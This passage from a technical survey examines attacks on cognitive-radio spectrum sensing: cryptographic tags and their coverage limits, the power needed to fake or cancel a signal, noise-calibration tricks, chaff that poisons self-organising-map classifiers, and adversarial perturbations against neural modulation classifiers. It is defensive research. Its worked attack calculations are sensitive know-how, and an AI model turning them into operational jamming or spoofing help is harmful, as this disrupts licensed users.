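Liu and Ning's repair, the time-synched link signature, makes the training sequence unpredictable. The transmitter and receiver share a key, and the transmitter uses the message authentication code of each frame as that frame's training sequence. It places the sequence at a random position and reveals the position only at the end of the frame. An attacker who wants to distort the training sequence of a genuine frame must therefore receive the whole frame before forwarding it. A timestamp in the frame exposes the delay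 if the frame lasts longer than the total timing error. At 54 megabits per second, frames of 7 to 68 bytes are long enough for timing errors of 1 to 10 microseconds.

With the repair, the receiver caught 94% of the attacker's signals and wrongly rejected 6% of genuine ones. In a separate test, forwarding a frame took 2.2 to 2.6 times as long as sending it directly. The test equipment could not timestamp signals at the antenna, so these times include computer processing.

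Before relying on the fingerprint, the receiver sends a timestamped request and the transmitter answers it. This exchange synchronises their clocks and establishes how long a frame should take. A helper node could do all this, but a television station does not share a key with its listeners or answer their requests. The repair can therefore protect the packets from which a secondary user learns a fingerprint, but not the later comparison with a television signal whose training sequences are public.

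The helper's own test is probably vulnerable too, because an attacker who can forge any fingerprint can forge one with a very strong first path. The attacker would need to know their channel to the helper, which they could learn from the helper's broadcasts because a radio path is normally the same in both directions. As with other imitations, several antennas would make forgery harder.

### A tag inside the primary signal

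A tag in the station's signal removes the need for fingerprints. *Physical-Layer Authentication* (Yu, Baras and Sadler, 2008) develops a general framework for superimposing a secret modulation on a waveform to send authentication along with the data. *Cryptographic link signatures for spectrum usage authentication in cognitive radio* (Tan, Borle and colleagues, 2011) proposes such a tag as a defence against primary user emulation. This requires changing the transmitter but not existing television sets.

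One version uses QPSK, a modulation that represents each pair of data bits by one of four phases: 45°, 135°, 225° or 315°. The transmitter shifts each phase by a small angle θ, towards the vertical axis for a tag bit of 1 and towards the horizontal axis for a 0. A symbol at 45° moves to 45° + θ or 45° − θ. A television only checks which quadrant the symbol is in, so it reads the same two data bits and treats the shift as noise. A secondary user checks which side of the diagonal the symbol is on and reads the tag bit.

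The difficulty is choosing θ. At 5.6°, a symbol is still about 39° from the television set's nearest decision boundary, but only 5.6° from the secondary user's. It therefore takes much less noise to corrupt the tag than the picture. A larger angle would protect the tag better but shrink the area in which television sets work.

Jiang, Zeng and colleagues (2012), in *On the Limitation of Embedding Cryptographic Signature for Primary Transmitter Authentication*, calculated how embedding a tag affects coverage. They required the station to keep 95% of its original coverage area, which limited θ to between 4.4° and 5.6°. They also required a receiver to recover all 160 bits of the tag with an error rate of one in ten billion, since a single wrong bit makes a tag useless. Under these requirements, secondary users in 66% to 87% of the original area could not authenticate the station, and the percentage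 depended mainly on the error-correcting code. In one case that kept 99% of the television coverage, it rose to 95%.

If a station originally reached 100 kilometres, television sets would still work up to about 97 kilometres away. Secondary users could read the tag only up to about 37 kilometres away with the code that Tan and colleagues used, or 58 with the strongest code that Jiang and colleagues tested. The station's power and the antenna heights cancel out of the comparison, so changing them does not help.

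Tan's co-authors Borle, Chen and Du extended the tags to other digital modulations in *A physical layer authentication scheme for countering primary user emulation attack* (2013). In *Physical Layer Spectrum Usage Authentication in Cognitive Radio* (2015), they used further analysis, supported by software-radio experiments, to reach the more favourable result that authentication can be made as reliable as desired with almost no harm to the primary user.

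The two findings may be compatible, because Jiang and colleagues considered a single transmission of the tag. Their strongest code spreads a tag over about 15,000 symbols, which a station sending 5 million symbols a second would transmit in 3 milliseconds. Chandrashekar and Lazos give 2 seconds as the FCC's limit for sensing, and a station could repeat the tag hundreds of times in that time. A receiver that combined the repeats could read a much weaker tag if it could still synchronise with the signal. But an attacker could record and replay the tag for as long as the station kept repeating it.

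Regulators can demand more of secondary users than of incumbents. *SafeDSA*, a 2015 design by Jin, Sun and colleagues, has each authorised secondary user put a cryptographic permit into its signal. The user sends one permit bit per frame by varying the length of the cyclic prefix, a repeated stretch at the start of each symbol that absorbs echoes. In tests with software radios, verifiers wrongly flagged authorised users at most 9.1% of the time and almost never missed a fake one. Extracting the permit was usually about a hundred times faster than in FEAT, an earlier scheme that hides the permit in small frequency shifts. Another predecessor, Gelato, reduces data throughput. Permits expose unauthorised secondary users but do not distinguish an emulator from a real television station, which has no permit either.

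### Why a listening radio cannot issue a challenge

The surest way to check that a tag is fresh is to require it to answer a new challenge. An active sensor can do this because it transmits a signal and measures the response. It can vary its signal at random and reject any response that does not match, including a recording of an earlier one.

A car that unlocks when its key is nearby can use this principle. In the kind of distance-bounding protocol that Leu and colleagues describe, the key first commits to a secret random number. The car sends a challenge, the key immediately replies with the number, and the car checks it against the commitment. The time until the reply arrives limits how far away the key can be, because signals cannot travel faster than light.

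A passive spectrum sensor only receives, so it cannot send the station a challenge. The station also has no receiver for one and would not change its broadcast in response. The closest substitute is a timestamp in a signed tag. The timestamp limits how old a replayed recording can be, but an attacker who relays the live signal quickly enough can stay within the allowed time.

Xie and Wang propose that a trusted base station deliberately transmit over a suspicious signal. Other radios note when the two signals begin to collide, calculate where the suspicious one comes from, and compare the result with the known position of the primary transmitter. The base station's transmission is not a challenge, since the suspicious transmitter never responds to it, so the method tests that transmitter's location rather than its knowledge of a key. If the signal is genuine, the test also interferes with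 the primary transmitter, which secondary users are supposed to protect.

### Arrival time as a test case

In secure distance measurement, unlike in spectrum sensing, both radios cooperate, share a key and can exchange challenges. Even so, designers long underestimated what the key had to protect, commonly believing that unpredictable bits were enough to stop an attacker from making a message seem to arrive early.

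The flaw lay in spreading each bit over a symbol made of many pulses, which radios do to reach farther. The receiver adds up the pulses to recover the bit. An attacker can start transmitting before the genuine symbol arrives, with a waveform that does not yet indicate either bit value. Once the genuine symbol begins, the attacker reads the bit from its first pulses and finishes its own symbol to match, at high power. The receiver adds up the whole symbol and gets the correct bit, but records an arrival time that is too early. With symbols one microsecond long, the sender can seem up to 300 metres closer.

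Very short symbols reduce the error but also the range. Another defence uses the key to randomise every pulse, but an attacker can guess the pulses one at a time and raise the power after each wrong guess, so that one strong correct pulse can outweigh the earlier mistakes. With ten pulses per symbol, the attacker has a 99.9% chance of guessing at least one correctly.

A message time-of-arrival code therefore includes a test of the waveform itself. Leu and colleagues define the code by three algorithms, which generate a key, turn a message and the key into a series of pulses, and check the received pulses. In their security definition, the attacker must send each pulse before seeing the genuine one, and wins if the check accepts the result.

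Their own design subtracts the expected pulses from the received signal and computes

D = (power left over) / (total received power)

An attacker who relies only on guessing produces a distortion, D, of about 1, while a genuine signal produces less. The receiver rejects any signal with more distortion than noise would cause at the system's maximum range. In one simulated example, the attacker guessed only 2 of the 10 pulses in each symbol correctly and still got every bit accepted, but the leftover power revealed the attack.

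An earlier design instead hides which pulses belong to which bit. It needs 16 pulses per bit to avoid bit errors at 92 metres with a clear line of sight, and at least 100 bits per message to limit the attacker's chance of success to about one in four billion. Attacks that delay the signal are harder to detect than attacks that make it seem to arrive early, because the receiver must look for traces of the original signal, which the attacker has tried to erase.

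In this case a key could protect a physical measurement, but only after designers built a test for that measurement. Spectrum sensors have no such test for power.

### When the tag is missing

Suppose stations did send tags and a secondary user detected a television signal without a valid one. The signal might come from an emulator, or from a real station whose tag is too weak to read. Leaving the channel would let an emulator succeed, but staying may interfere with a real station. By Jiang and colleagues' calculation, this dilemma would arise across most of the station's coverage area.

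An attacker could exploit a radio that ignores untagged signals by using interference to corrupt a real station's tag. The radio would then mistake the station for an impostor and transmit over it. An attacker could therefore hide a busy channel more easily from a radio with a badly designed tag check than from one with an energy detector.

| Question | Does a valid, fresh tag settle it? | Reason |
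|---|---|---|
| Is this transmitter on? | Yes | Only the key holder can produce the tag, and its freshness rules out an old recording. |
| Did the signal come directly from it? | Only with a strict timing check | An attacker can relay a live signal with its tag intact. |
| Is the measured power right? | No | Other transmitters can add power, and a relay can amplify the signal. |
| Is nobody else transmitting? | No | A receiver may still read the tag when other signals overlap with it. |
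| Is the channel free when no valid tag appears? | No | The tag may be too weak to read, or interference may have corrupted it. |

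## How much power it takes to fake or hide a signal

Most spectrum sensors have no cryptographic key to check, so the limits on an attacker are mostly physical. An attacker needs very little power to make an idle channel look busy, but usually needs more power and far more precision to make a busy channel look idle. A badly calibrated detector or a learned classifier can make hiding a signal easier.

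### Making an idle channel look busy

Consider an energy detector that averages N = 1,000 complex samples. The noise has a power of 1, and the designer accepts false alarms on 1% of idle readings. For noise alone, the average power M has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1/√N, or about 0.0316. With this many samples M closely follows a bell curve, which exceeds its mean by more than 2.326 standard deviations 1% of the time. The threshold is therefore

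λ = 1 + 2.326 × 0.0316 ≈ 1.074

Now an attacker sends a noise-like signal that arrives with power P. The total still looks like noise, but with mean power 1 + P and a standard deviation of (1 + P)/√N. The detector reports "busy" with probability

P_busy = Q( (λ − 1 − P) · √N / (1 + P) )

where Q(x) is the chance that a bell-curve variable lies more than x standard deviations above its mean.

If the attacker's signal arrives 10 dB below the noise, P is 0.1. The mean rises to 1.1 and the standard deviation to 0.0348, which puts the threshold 0.76 standard deviations below the mean. The detector then reports "busy" about 78% of the time. Doubling the signal's power, to 7 dB below the noise, raises P to about 0.2 and puts the threshold 3.3 standard deviations below the mean, so the detector reports "busy" more than 99.9% of the time.

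A more sensitive detector takes less power to fool. With 10,000 samples, the threshold drops to 1.023, and a fake signal 12.5 dB below the noise fools the detector 99.9% of the time. Each tenfold increase in samples lets the detector find genuine signals roughly 5 dB weaker and lowers the power an attacker needs by the same amount.

### What distance costs the attacker

In open space, received power falls with the square of the distance (Čapkun, 2021, *Physical Layer & Telecommunications Security*), and objects along the way cause further losses. Engineers often model these losses with an exponent larger than 2. *Message Integrity Protection over Wireless Channel by Countering Signal Cancellation* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2015) uses 3 in its simulations, so doubling the distance weakens the attacker's signal by 9 dB instead of 6.

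Suppose the detector's noise is −100 dBm, as in the earlier television example, so the attacker's signal must arrive at −107 dBm. At 600 MHz, with antennas that favour no direction, the attacker must transmit roughly the following power:

| Distance | Open space (exponent 2) | Obstructed path (exponent 3 from 1 metre) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.13 microwatts | 13 microwatts |
| 1 km | 13 microwatts | 13 milliwatts |
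| 10 km | 1.3 milliwatts | 13 watts |

An attacker close to the sensor also needs less power to match a real station's signal strength. From 500 metres away, an attacker can match a station 50 kilometres away with a ten-thousandth of its power in open space, or a millionth where the path-loss exponent is 3. If the sensor looks for a particular waveform, the attacker has to copy it, but this doesn't require a more powerful transmitter.

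### Cancelling a signal

To hide a signal from a well-calibrated energy detector, an attacker must remove the signal's energy at the antenna. This requires sending a copy that arrives with the same strength and the opposite phase, so the two waves cancel.

Let g be the copy's amplitude relative to the original and φ its phase error, with g = 1 and φ = 0 for a perfect copy. The receiver gets the original multiplied by 1 − g·exp(jφ). The fraction of the power left over is

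L = |1 − g·exp(jφ)|² = (1 − g·cos φ)² + (g·sin φ)² = 1 + g² − 2g·cos φ

A 10° phase error alone leaves 3% of the signal's power, or about −15 dB. A 1 dB amplitude error alone leaves about −19 dB if the cancelling copy is too weak and −18 dB if it is too strong. At 600 MHz, 10° of phase corresponds to a path difference of 14 millimetres.

An equal-strength copy meant to cancel the signal instead increases the received power if its phase error exceeds 60°. An error of 180° quadruples the power, and a random phase doubles it on average.

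How much cancellation the attacker needs depends on the strength of the primary signal. For the 1,000-sample detector to report "idle" 90% of the time, the leftover signal must be about 15 dB below the noise. With a perfect amplitude match, the requirements are:

| Primary signal relative to noise | Cancellation needed | Largest phase error |
|---|---|---|
| −10 dB | 5 dB | 33° |
| 0 dB | 15 dB | 10° |
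| 10 dB | 25 dB | 3° |
| 20 dB | 35 dB | 1° |

The copy must also arrive about as strongly as the primary signal. For a signal 10 dB above the noise, this takes 50 times the power needed to make an idle channel look busy. Signals close to the detection limit, which sensitive detectors are built to find, are much easier to hide.

Real signals occupy a range of frequencies, so the copy's delay matters too. Suppose an attacker picks up a television signal 6 MHz wide and repeats it, and the copy travels 3 metres farther than the original. The copy then arrives 10 nanoseconds late. Even if its phase is right at the centre of the channel, it is wrong by about 11° at the edges, and the leftover power averages 19 dB below the original signal. If the copy travels 30 metres farther, the error at the edges reaches 108°, and the copy removes almost nothing. An attacker who can predict the signal can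 avoid the delay by transmitting early, so a known, repeating sequence is easier to cancel than unpredictable data.

### Cancellation in the laboratory

*Investigation of Signal and Message Manipulations on the Wireless Channel* (Pöpper, Tippenhauer and colleagues, 2011) calls this attack signal annihilation. The attacker repeats the sender's signal half a carrier cycle late, without needing to know what it contains. The copy automatically has the right carrier frequency.

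In a simulation with a signal 30 dB above the noise, the best delay weakened the signal by about 28 dB. Adding whole carrier cycles to that delay worked almost as well. When the researchers added delayed copies to recordings of real transmissions, the best result was a few decibels worse.

They then built the attack from two directional antennas joined by a cable. One pointed at the transmitter, and the other relayed the signal towards a receiver 2 metres from the transmitter. Both antennas stood about a metre from the direct path. The researchers adjusted the phase by changing the distance between the antennas, and the strength by turning one slightly away from the receiver. The received signal fell by about 23 dB, to the noise level. By the formula above, the phase error can't have been more than about 4°.

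The experiment shows that simple equipment can cancel a signal, but the conditions were very favourable. Nothing moved, the distances were short, and the researchers could watch the result as they adjusted the antennas. Over longer distances the attacker would need an amplifier. Pöpper and colleagues conclude that an attacker who can measure a static environment precisely may delete signals reliably, but that success depends on chance when radios move or reflections change. Tracking a changing channel usually requires feedback from the receiver.

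A fixed rooftop sensor with a clear view of a television mast is closer to the static case than a phone in a city street. The attacker also gets a little feedback, because the sensor may start transmitting once it classifies the channel as idle. But using several sensors makes the attack much harder, because cancelling the signal at one antenna does not cancel it at another a few metres away.

*Digital radio signal cancellation attacks* (2019) re-examined the threat in light of advances in software-defined radio. Link and colleagues cite experiments showing that cancellation is feasible with such equipment if the attacker is well synchronised, well positioned and knows the channel.

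### Integrity codes

Integrity codes, which protect messages between devices that share no key, depend on signals being hard to cancel. Each bit has one silent time slot and one filled with a random signal. To change a bit undetected, an attacker must fill the silent slot and cancel the signal in the other, but can't prepare a copy of that signal in advance because it is random.

Čapkun points out that the receiver must know when the sender is transmitting and that the two are within range of each other. Otherwise, an attacker could send a complete message while the real sender was silent. The code also doesn't ensure that the message gets through, since anyone can transmit in the silent slots and make the receiver reject it.

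Using two slots for every bit is slow, so Hou and colleagues send the message normally and protect only its cryptographic hash, a short digest that changes unpredictably if the message does. Changing the message alters about half the bits of the hash, and the attacker has to empty one full slot for each altered bit, or about 128 slots for a 256-bit hash. If the attacker had an independent 90% chance of emptying each slot, the attack would succeed about once in 700,000 attempts. In a static room, however, the outcomes for different slots would not be independent, because an attacker who had found the right phase for one slot could probably use it for the next.

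### A channel the attacker cannot predict

Hou and colleagues calculated how well an attacker must know the channel to cancel a signal. They assume that the attacker knows the transmitted signal x exactly, but has only an estimate g of the channel h from sender to receiver. (Here g is a channel estimate, not the amplitude ratio used earlier.) The attacker multiplies the estimate by a chosen factor a, and the receiver gets

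y = (h + a·g)·x + n

where n is noise. They split the channel into a steady part, which they assume the attacker can cancel completely, and a part that changes as reflections change. If r is the correlation between the changing part and the attacker's estimate of it, the best choice of a leaves a fraction 1 − |r|² of that part's power.

Even a good estimate of the channel leaves the attacker with a lot of energy to cancel. A correlation of 0.9 between the estimate and the channel leaves 19% of the changing part's power, or about −7 dB. Removing 25 dB would take a correlation above 0.998. If the estimate has no correlation with the channel, the attacker does best to send nothing against the changing part, since any signal would only add energy. In simulations, the average leftover power was 46% at a correlation of 0.7 and 87% at 0.3, close to the formula's 51% and 91%.

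Their defence estimates how predictable the channel is. The receiver measures the channel repeatedly, predicts each value from earlier ones as an attacker might, and calculates the correlation between prediction and measurement. It then tells the sender how many symbols to put in each full slot, so that the attacker is very unlikely to cancel all of them.

Hou and colleagues tested this with two software radios half a metre apart on a table. They ran one test in an undisturbed room and another with an electric fan blowing on strips of aluminium foil hung from the transmitting antenna. The fan and foil made the changing part of the channel about 12 dB stronger. At a detection threshold of −60 dBm, the calculated number of symbols per slot fell from 217 to 7.5. At −90 dBm, it fell only from 2.2 to 1.5.

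These figures come from measured channels and the theory, and no attacker actually transmitted a cancelling signal. The undisturbed channel may also have been more predictable than it seemed, because its small changes were barely above the measurement noise. That noise makes the channel look less predictable to the receiver, but it does not stop an attacker from cancelling the real signal.

A spectrum sensor might use the idea without changing the primary transmitter, by moving its own antenna or disturbing the reflections around it. That would make the phase harder for the attacker to track, but the sensor would still have to detect whatever energy the attacker failed to remove.

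Link and colleagues rely on delay instead. They modified the Wi-Fi chips in smartphones to send integrity codes in 4-microsecond slots, filled with random samples that change every 50 nanoseconds. They recorded a phone's signal with a software radio and simulated an attacker who repeats the signal to cancel it. The attacker knew every channel perfectly, reacted instantly and could predict the rest of each sample once it began, but the copy had to travel farther than the original signal. Even from 1 metre away, the attacker could not cancel the signal completely, and the full slots remained recognisable.

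This protection is weaker for a narrower signal. A 6 MHz television channel changes about a third as fast as the 20 MHz signal, so a relay could add about three times as much path length and still cancel the same share of the power.

### When the detector does not know its noise power

The calculations for the energy detector assumed that its noise power was known exactly. Small, unavoidable errors in a detector's model of its surroundings are enough to create a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) limit below which longer observation does not help. *SNR Walls for Signal Detection* (Tandra and Sahai, 2008) calls this limit an "SNR wall".

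For an energy detector, the wall follows from a short calculation. Suppose the noise is nominally 1 but could be anywhere from 1/α to α. To avoid false alarms in the noisiest case, the threshold must be at least α. A primary signal of power P produces an average of only 1/α + P in the quietest case. If that is below α, more samples only make the detector more certain to miss it. Reliable detection therefore requires

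P > α − 1/α

If the noise power is uncertain by ±1 dB, α is 1.26 and the SNR wall is 0.46, or about −3.3 dB, relative to the nominal noise power. Dividing by the lowest possible noise power instead gives the formula α² − 1 and the −2.3 dB that Sohrabi and colleagues report.

Allowing for this uncertainty makes a signal harder to fake but easier to hide. With 1,000 samples, the 1% threshold rises from 1.074 to about 1.35. If the noise is actually at its nominal level, an attacker now needs a signal 3 dB below the noise, instead of 7 dB below, to make an idle channel look busy 99.9% of the time. To have a 90% chance of hiding a primary signal 10 dB above the noise, the attacker needs about 15 dB of cancellation instead of 25 dB, and can get the phase wrong by 10° instead of 3°.

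A radio that measures its noise through the antenna is more vulnerable because an attacker can hide a signal from it without cancelling anything. Suppose the radio's normal noise has power 1, and the attacker transmits noise of power 1 while the radio calibrates. The radio measures a total of 2 and sets its threshold at about 2.15. The attacker then stops just as a primary signal of power 1 begins. The total is still 2, so the detector reports "idle" 99% of the time.

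This attack requires roughly the right power but no phase control. The attacker must also know when the radio calibrates and when the primary user starts. An attacker without that knowledge could transmit all the time, but the attacking signal would have to be about 15 dB stronger than the primary signal at the sensor to hide it 90% of the time. Calibrating with the antenna disconnected blocks both versions of the attack.

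### Changing the label instead of the energy

A learned classifier weakens the asymmetry between adding and removing energy. If a radio leaves the channel only when its classifier outputs "radar", an attacker can keep the radio there by adding a signal that makes the classifier give the combined signal another label. The attacker does not need to remove the radar's energy.

An added signal can change the data a receiver decodes even when it is useless for hiding the transmission. Pöpper and colleagues took recorded QPSK signals, which carry two bits per symbol, and added symbols with twice the power and no control of the carrier phase. This changed at least one bit in 58% to 71% of cases, counting errors in neighbouring symbols. By the leftover-power formula, a signal that strong with a random phase would triple the received energy on average, so it would not hide the transmission from an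 energy detector.

A signal classifier is harder to mislead with random errors than a symbol decoder, because it bases each label on hundreds or thousands of samples. An attacker could still use overshadowing, sending a signal so strong that the receiver registers it instead of the genuine one. LibIQ, for example, keeps only the samples around the strongest part of each block, so a stronger peak elsewhere in the block might cause it to discard the radar signal before the neural network processes it. An attacker who knows enough about the classifier to compute an adversarial perturbation may need far less power.

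How the radio uses the classifier's label matters as much as the classifier itself. If the radio leaves the channel whenever it detects high power, regardless of the label, an attacker gains nothing by getting a strong radar signal mislabelled. But this rule removes the main benefit of having a classifier and lets anyone with a weak transmitter keep the radio off the channel.

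## Simulated attacks on signal classifiers

An attacker has two ways to mislead a radio that relies on a signal classifier. If the classifier keeps learning from the signals it receives, the attacker can shift the boundaries between its classes. Once training is over, those boundaries are fixed, and the attacker has to alter signals so that they cross them. Researchers have studied both attacks mainly in software, by simulating or recording signals, adding the attack numerically, and running the classifier on the result.

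### Shifting a boundary

Unsupervised learning groups signals by similarity, without human-labelled examples. A radio that learns this way can adapt to signals its designers did not foresee, but anyone with a transmitter can add to its training data. Clancy and Khawar (2009), in *Security threats to signal classifiers using self-organizing maps*, showed how to exploit this in a self-organising map, a grid of points called neurons that spread out over the types of signal the radio receives.

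The radio reduces each signal x to a short list of features F(x), such as how much the signal varies. Each neuron j holds a list of the same length, its weights w_j. The neuron whose weights are nearest to F(x) wins, and the winner and its neighbours then move towards the new signal:

w_j ← w_j + η · a_j · (F(x) − w_j)

Here η is the learning rate, and a_j is 1 for the winner, 0.5 for its neighbours and 0 for all other neurons. The radio then divides the neurons into groups and treats one group as the primary user's.

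Khawar (2010), in *Spectrum Sensing Security in Cognitive Radio Networks*, derives the signal an attacker needs to move one neuron across the border. The border neuron must win, and the update must leave it closer to its neighbour on the primary user's side than to the one on the other side. In a hypothetical map with one feature, three neurons have weights 4.0, 5.1 and 6.0. The middle one counts as secondary because it is closer to 6.0. The attacker sends a signal of 4.6, and the middle neuron wins. If η is 0.4, the weights move to 4.12, 4.90 and 5.72. The middle neuron is now closer to the left one and joins the primary user's group.

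By repeating this step, the attacker can extend the primary user's group until it includes the attacker's ordinary signals. Clancy and Khawar conclude that a temporary manipulation can make other radios permanently mistake the attacker for a primary user. This is a belief manipulation attack. "Permanently" may be too strong, because a map that keeps learning could drift back as ordinary signals arrive.

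An attacker who wants to move chosen neurons must know their weights. Khawar also simulated cruder attacks that flood the map with extra signals, called chaff. In a connection attack, the attacker places chaff between their own signals and the primary user's so that the two groups merge. To do this, the attacker must know the primary user's features. A point-cluster attack puts all the chaff in one place, and a random-noise attack scatters it everywhere.

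Most of these simulations used points in a three-dimensional feature space instead of waveforms. Khawar trained a map on 600 points plus the chaff, divided the neurons into two groups, and averaged the results of 200 runs. The division used either k-means, which forms a fixed number of groups around their average positions, or a "weighted" form of hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The table shows how often the radio mistook the attacker for the primary user.

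| Attack | k-means, attacker resembles other secondary users | Weighted, attacker resembles other secondary users | k-means, all three types equally different | Weighted, all three types equally different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 35% | 42% |
| Connection | 0% | 0% | 36% | 75% |
| Point cluster | 38% | 11% | 100% | 98% |
| Random noise | 0% | 39% | 58% | 55% |

The figures for equally different signals are high largely because of the set-up. An algorithm that has to sort three signal types into two groups must merge two of them, and by chance it would merge the attacker with the primary user about a third of the time. The connection attack therefore had almost no effect on k-means, although it worked against weighted clustering.

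The point-cluster attack succeeds because the chaff takes up one of the two groups and forces all other signals into the other. With k-means and equally different signals, the radio also labelled every legitimate secondary user as primary, so the attacker gained no advantage over them. A classifier that could form a third group might have separated the chaff, and Khawar recommends estimating the number of groups from the data.

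The attacks also required a lot of chaff. Against weighted clustering with equally different signals, the connection attack succeeded 52% of the time with 200 chaff points and 81% with 600, at which point the attacker was supplying half of the training data. (The 75% in the table comes from a separate set of results.)

Khawar then built chaff from simulated waveforms. The primary user sent analogue FM, the secondary users BPSK (one bit per symbol), and the attacker 16-QAM (four bits per symbol). The attacker mixed the two signals it wanted to connect:

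x_chaff = β · x_FM + (1 − β) · x_QAM, with β drawn at random between 0 and 1

Before the attack, the map's clearest boundary separated FM from both digital signals. Afterwards, the map grouped the attacker's 16-QAM with FM and left BPSK on its own. The attacker's normal transmissions would then be classified as a primary user's, even though they didn't imitate one. The demonstration gives no error rate, but it shows that an attacker can produce suitable chaff from ordinary waveforms. Clancy, Khawar and Newman (2011) later developed countermeasures in *Robust Signal Classification Using Unsupervised Learning*.

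### How to compute an adversarial perturbation

Deep neural networks usually stop learning before anyone deploys them, so chaff has no effect on them. An attacker can instead add an adversarial perturbation, a small signal computed to make the classifier give a wrong answer. If x is the received signal and δ the perturbation, the attacker looks for the weakest δ that changes the label:

minimise Σ |δ(n)|², subject to label(x + δ) ≠ label(x) and Σ |δ(n)|² ≤ P_max

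where P_max is the most energy the attacker can or wants to use. Solving this exactly is difficult for a neural network, so attackers approximate. The best-known shortcut is the fast gradient sign method:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The network's loss L measures how badly its output fits the true label y. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input number. The method keeps only the sign of each rate and moves every input number by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss. An attacker who wants a specific wrong label reduces the loss for that label instead.

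Radio samples are complex, so the method changes the real and imaginary parts separately, and each sample of the perturbation has power 2ε². For a signal of average power P_s, a perturbation R decibels weaker therefore needs

ε = √( (P_s / 2) · 10^(−R/10) )

A linear classifier shows why such weak signals can work. Suppose it receives 128 complex samples, or 256 real numbers x_i, each equal to +1 or −1. It multiplies each number by a weight w_i, also +1 or −1, adds the products, and reports "radar" if the sum is positive. One radar signal matches the weights in 138 places and differs from them in 118, so its sum is 20.

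The attacker subtracts 0.08 · w_i from every number. Each change lowers the score by 0.08, and together they lower it by 20.48, to −0.48. The classifier no longer reports "radar", although the perturbation is 22 dB weaker than the signal.

Random noise with the same power as the perturbation would change the score by only about 0.08 × √256 = 1.28, because most of its effects cancel out. To change the label even 16% of the time, noise would need 244 times the perturbation's power, making it stronger than the radar signal. The attacker's advantage comes from coordinating many tiny changes, so it tends to grow with the number of inputs.

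A neural network often behaves almost linearly near a given input. Projected gradient descent (PGD) accounts for the remaining nonlinearity by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. A universal perturbation is a single waveform that changes the labels a classifier assigns to many different signals. It usually needs more power than a perturbation designed for one signal, but the attacker can prepare it without knowing what the victim will receive.

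### Early tests on modulation classifiers

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018) was the first paper to try such attacks on a network that recognises modulation. A radio might use this kind of network to distinguish a primary user's signal from others. Sadeghi and Larsson attacked VT-CNN2, a small network that classifies blocks of 128 samples, using a public set of 220,000 simulated signals with 11 types of modulation.

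The attack computed a perturbation towards each wrong label, searched for the smallest amplitude that fooled the classifier, and kept the weakest of these perturbations. When the attacker had full knowledge of the network and the exact input, a perturbation about as strong as the noise caused 100% misclassification at all three SNRs tested. Perturbations ten or more times weaker than the noise still reduced accuracy considerably.

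Sadeghi and Larsson halved a neural network classifier's accuracy with a universal perturbation 10 dB weaker than the signal. Noise of the same power did far less damage. They computed the perturbation in about 0.3 seconds by finding the direction that the perturbations for 50 sample signals had most in common. A second perturbation, computed on a substitute network with a different design and shifted randomly in time, worked almost as well. An attacker might therefore not need access to the victim's network or exact timing. But Sadeghi and Larsson assumed that the attacker had access to the victim's training data, and they did not simulate the channel the perturbation would pass through to reach the classifier.

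*Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) distinguished attacks by where the perturbation enters. An attacker with direct access changes the numbers at the classifier's input. In a "self-protect" attack, a transmitter adds the perturbation to its own signal to hide its modulation from an eavesdropper. In a "cover" attack, a separate transmitter adds it to someone else's signal. Hiding a radar from a spectrum sensor would be a cover attack, the only one of the three types that the paper left for future work.

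An attacker with direct access to the network and full knowledge of it pushed accuracy below random guessing with a gradient-sign perturbation 10 dB weaker than the signal. Noise had to be 8 dB stronger than the perturbation to do the same damage. That advantage is considerable, but much smaller than in the linear example. Flowers and colleagues also compared networks with inputs of 128, 256 and 512 samples. The longest input gave the best accuracy without an attack and the worst once the perturbation was less than 15 dB weaker than the signal.

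In the self-protect tests, Flowers and colleagues counted the bit errors the attacker caused in its own transmission. They call these attacks "over the air", but they simulated the transmission in software, with noise and errors in timing and frequency. For BPSK, a perturbation 4 dB weaker than the signal brought the eavesdropper's accuracy close to zero. At SNRs above 15 dB, this had no noticeable effect on the intended receiver. At about 10 dB, the attacker needed roughly 4 dB more power to keep its original error rate. With a perturbation 8 dB weaker than the signal, it needed only 2 dB more power, but the eavesdropper still recognised the modulation 20% of the time.

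Perturbations cause more bit errors in faster modulations. With 16-QAM, a perturbation 4 dB weaker than the signal corrupted about 16% of the sender's bits even without noise, and one of equal strength corrupted 25%. A sender who hides this way may therefore harm its own receiver more than the eavesdropper. An attacker who covers someone else's signal doesn't have this concern unless the other user is an ally.

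Small receiver errors also weakened the attack. A frequency error of 0.1% of the sampling rate raised the eavesdropper's accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Starting the 128-sample block four samples (half a symbol) late raised it by 20 points when the perturbation was 12 dB weaker than the signal. These perturbations depended on precise alignment, unlike the universal ones that Sadeghi and Larsson shifted in time.

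### Adding the attacker's channel

*Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) simulates a separate attacker whose signal crosses a fading channel before it reaches the classifier. The attacker's power limit applies to the perturbation as it leaves the antenna, so distance also weakens the attack.

At low power, a perturbation designed without accounting for this channel barely reduced accuracy. The linear example suggests why. If the channel rotates the perturbation's phase by an angle φ, the score falls by 20.48 · cos φ instead of 20.48. The attack fails once φ exceeds about 12°, and at 180° it raises the radar's score to about 40. With more power, the attack would tolerate a larger φ, but only up to 90°.

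An attacker who knows the channel can correct for it. One method divides the ideal perturbation by the channel gain so that it arrives in its original shape, but this puts most of the power into the samples with the weakest gains. It performed worse than multiplying the perturbation by the complex conjugate of the gain, which corrects the phase and puts more power where the channel is strong. The methods perform differently because the simulation gives each of the 128 samples its own gain. If the gain were constant across the block, both methods would send almost the same signal, and the attacker would have only one phase and one amplitude to learn.

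Kim and colleagues then tested attackers who knew less. Knowing the channel mattered more than knowing the input. A universal perturbation based on 40 earlier signals and the exact channel outperformed one designed for the exact input with only statistical knowledge of the channel. An attack using a substitute network of the same design, trained on different data, worked about as well as one with statistical channel knowledge. When the substitute had one extra layer, the attack did little better at high power than one that ignored the channel. This is less favourable to the attacker than Sadeghi and Larsson's result with a substitute network. In all these tests, the attacker's signal was synchronised with the transmitter's.

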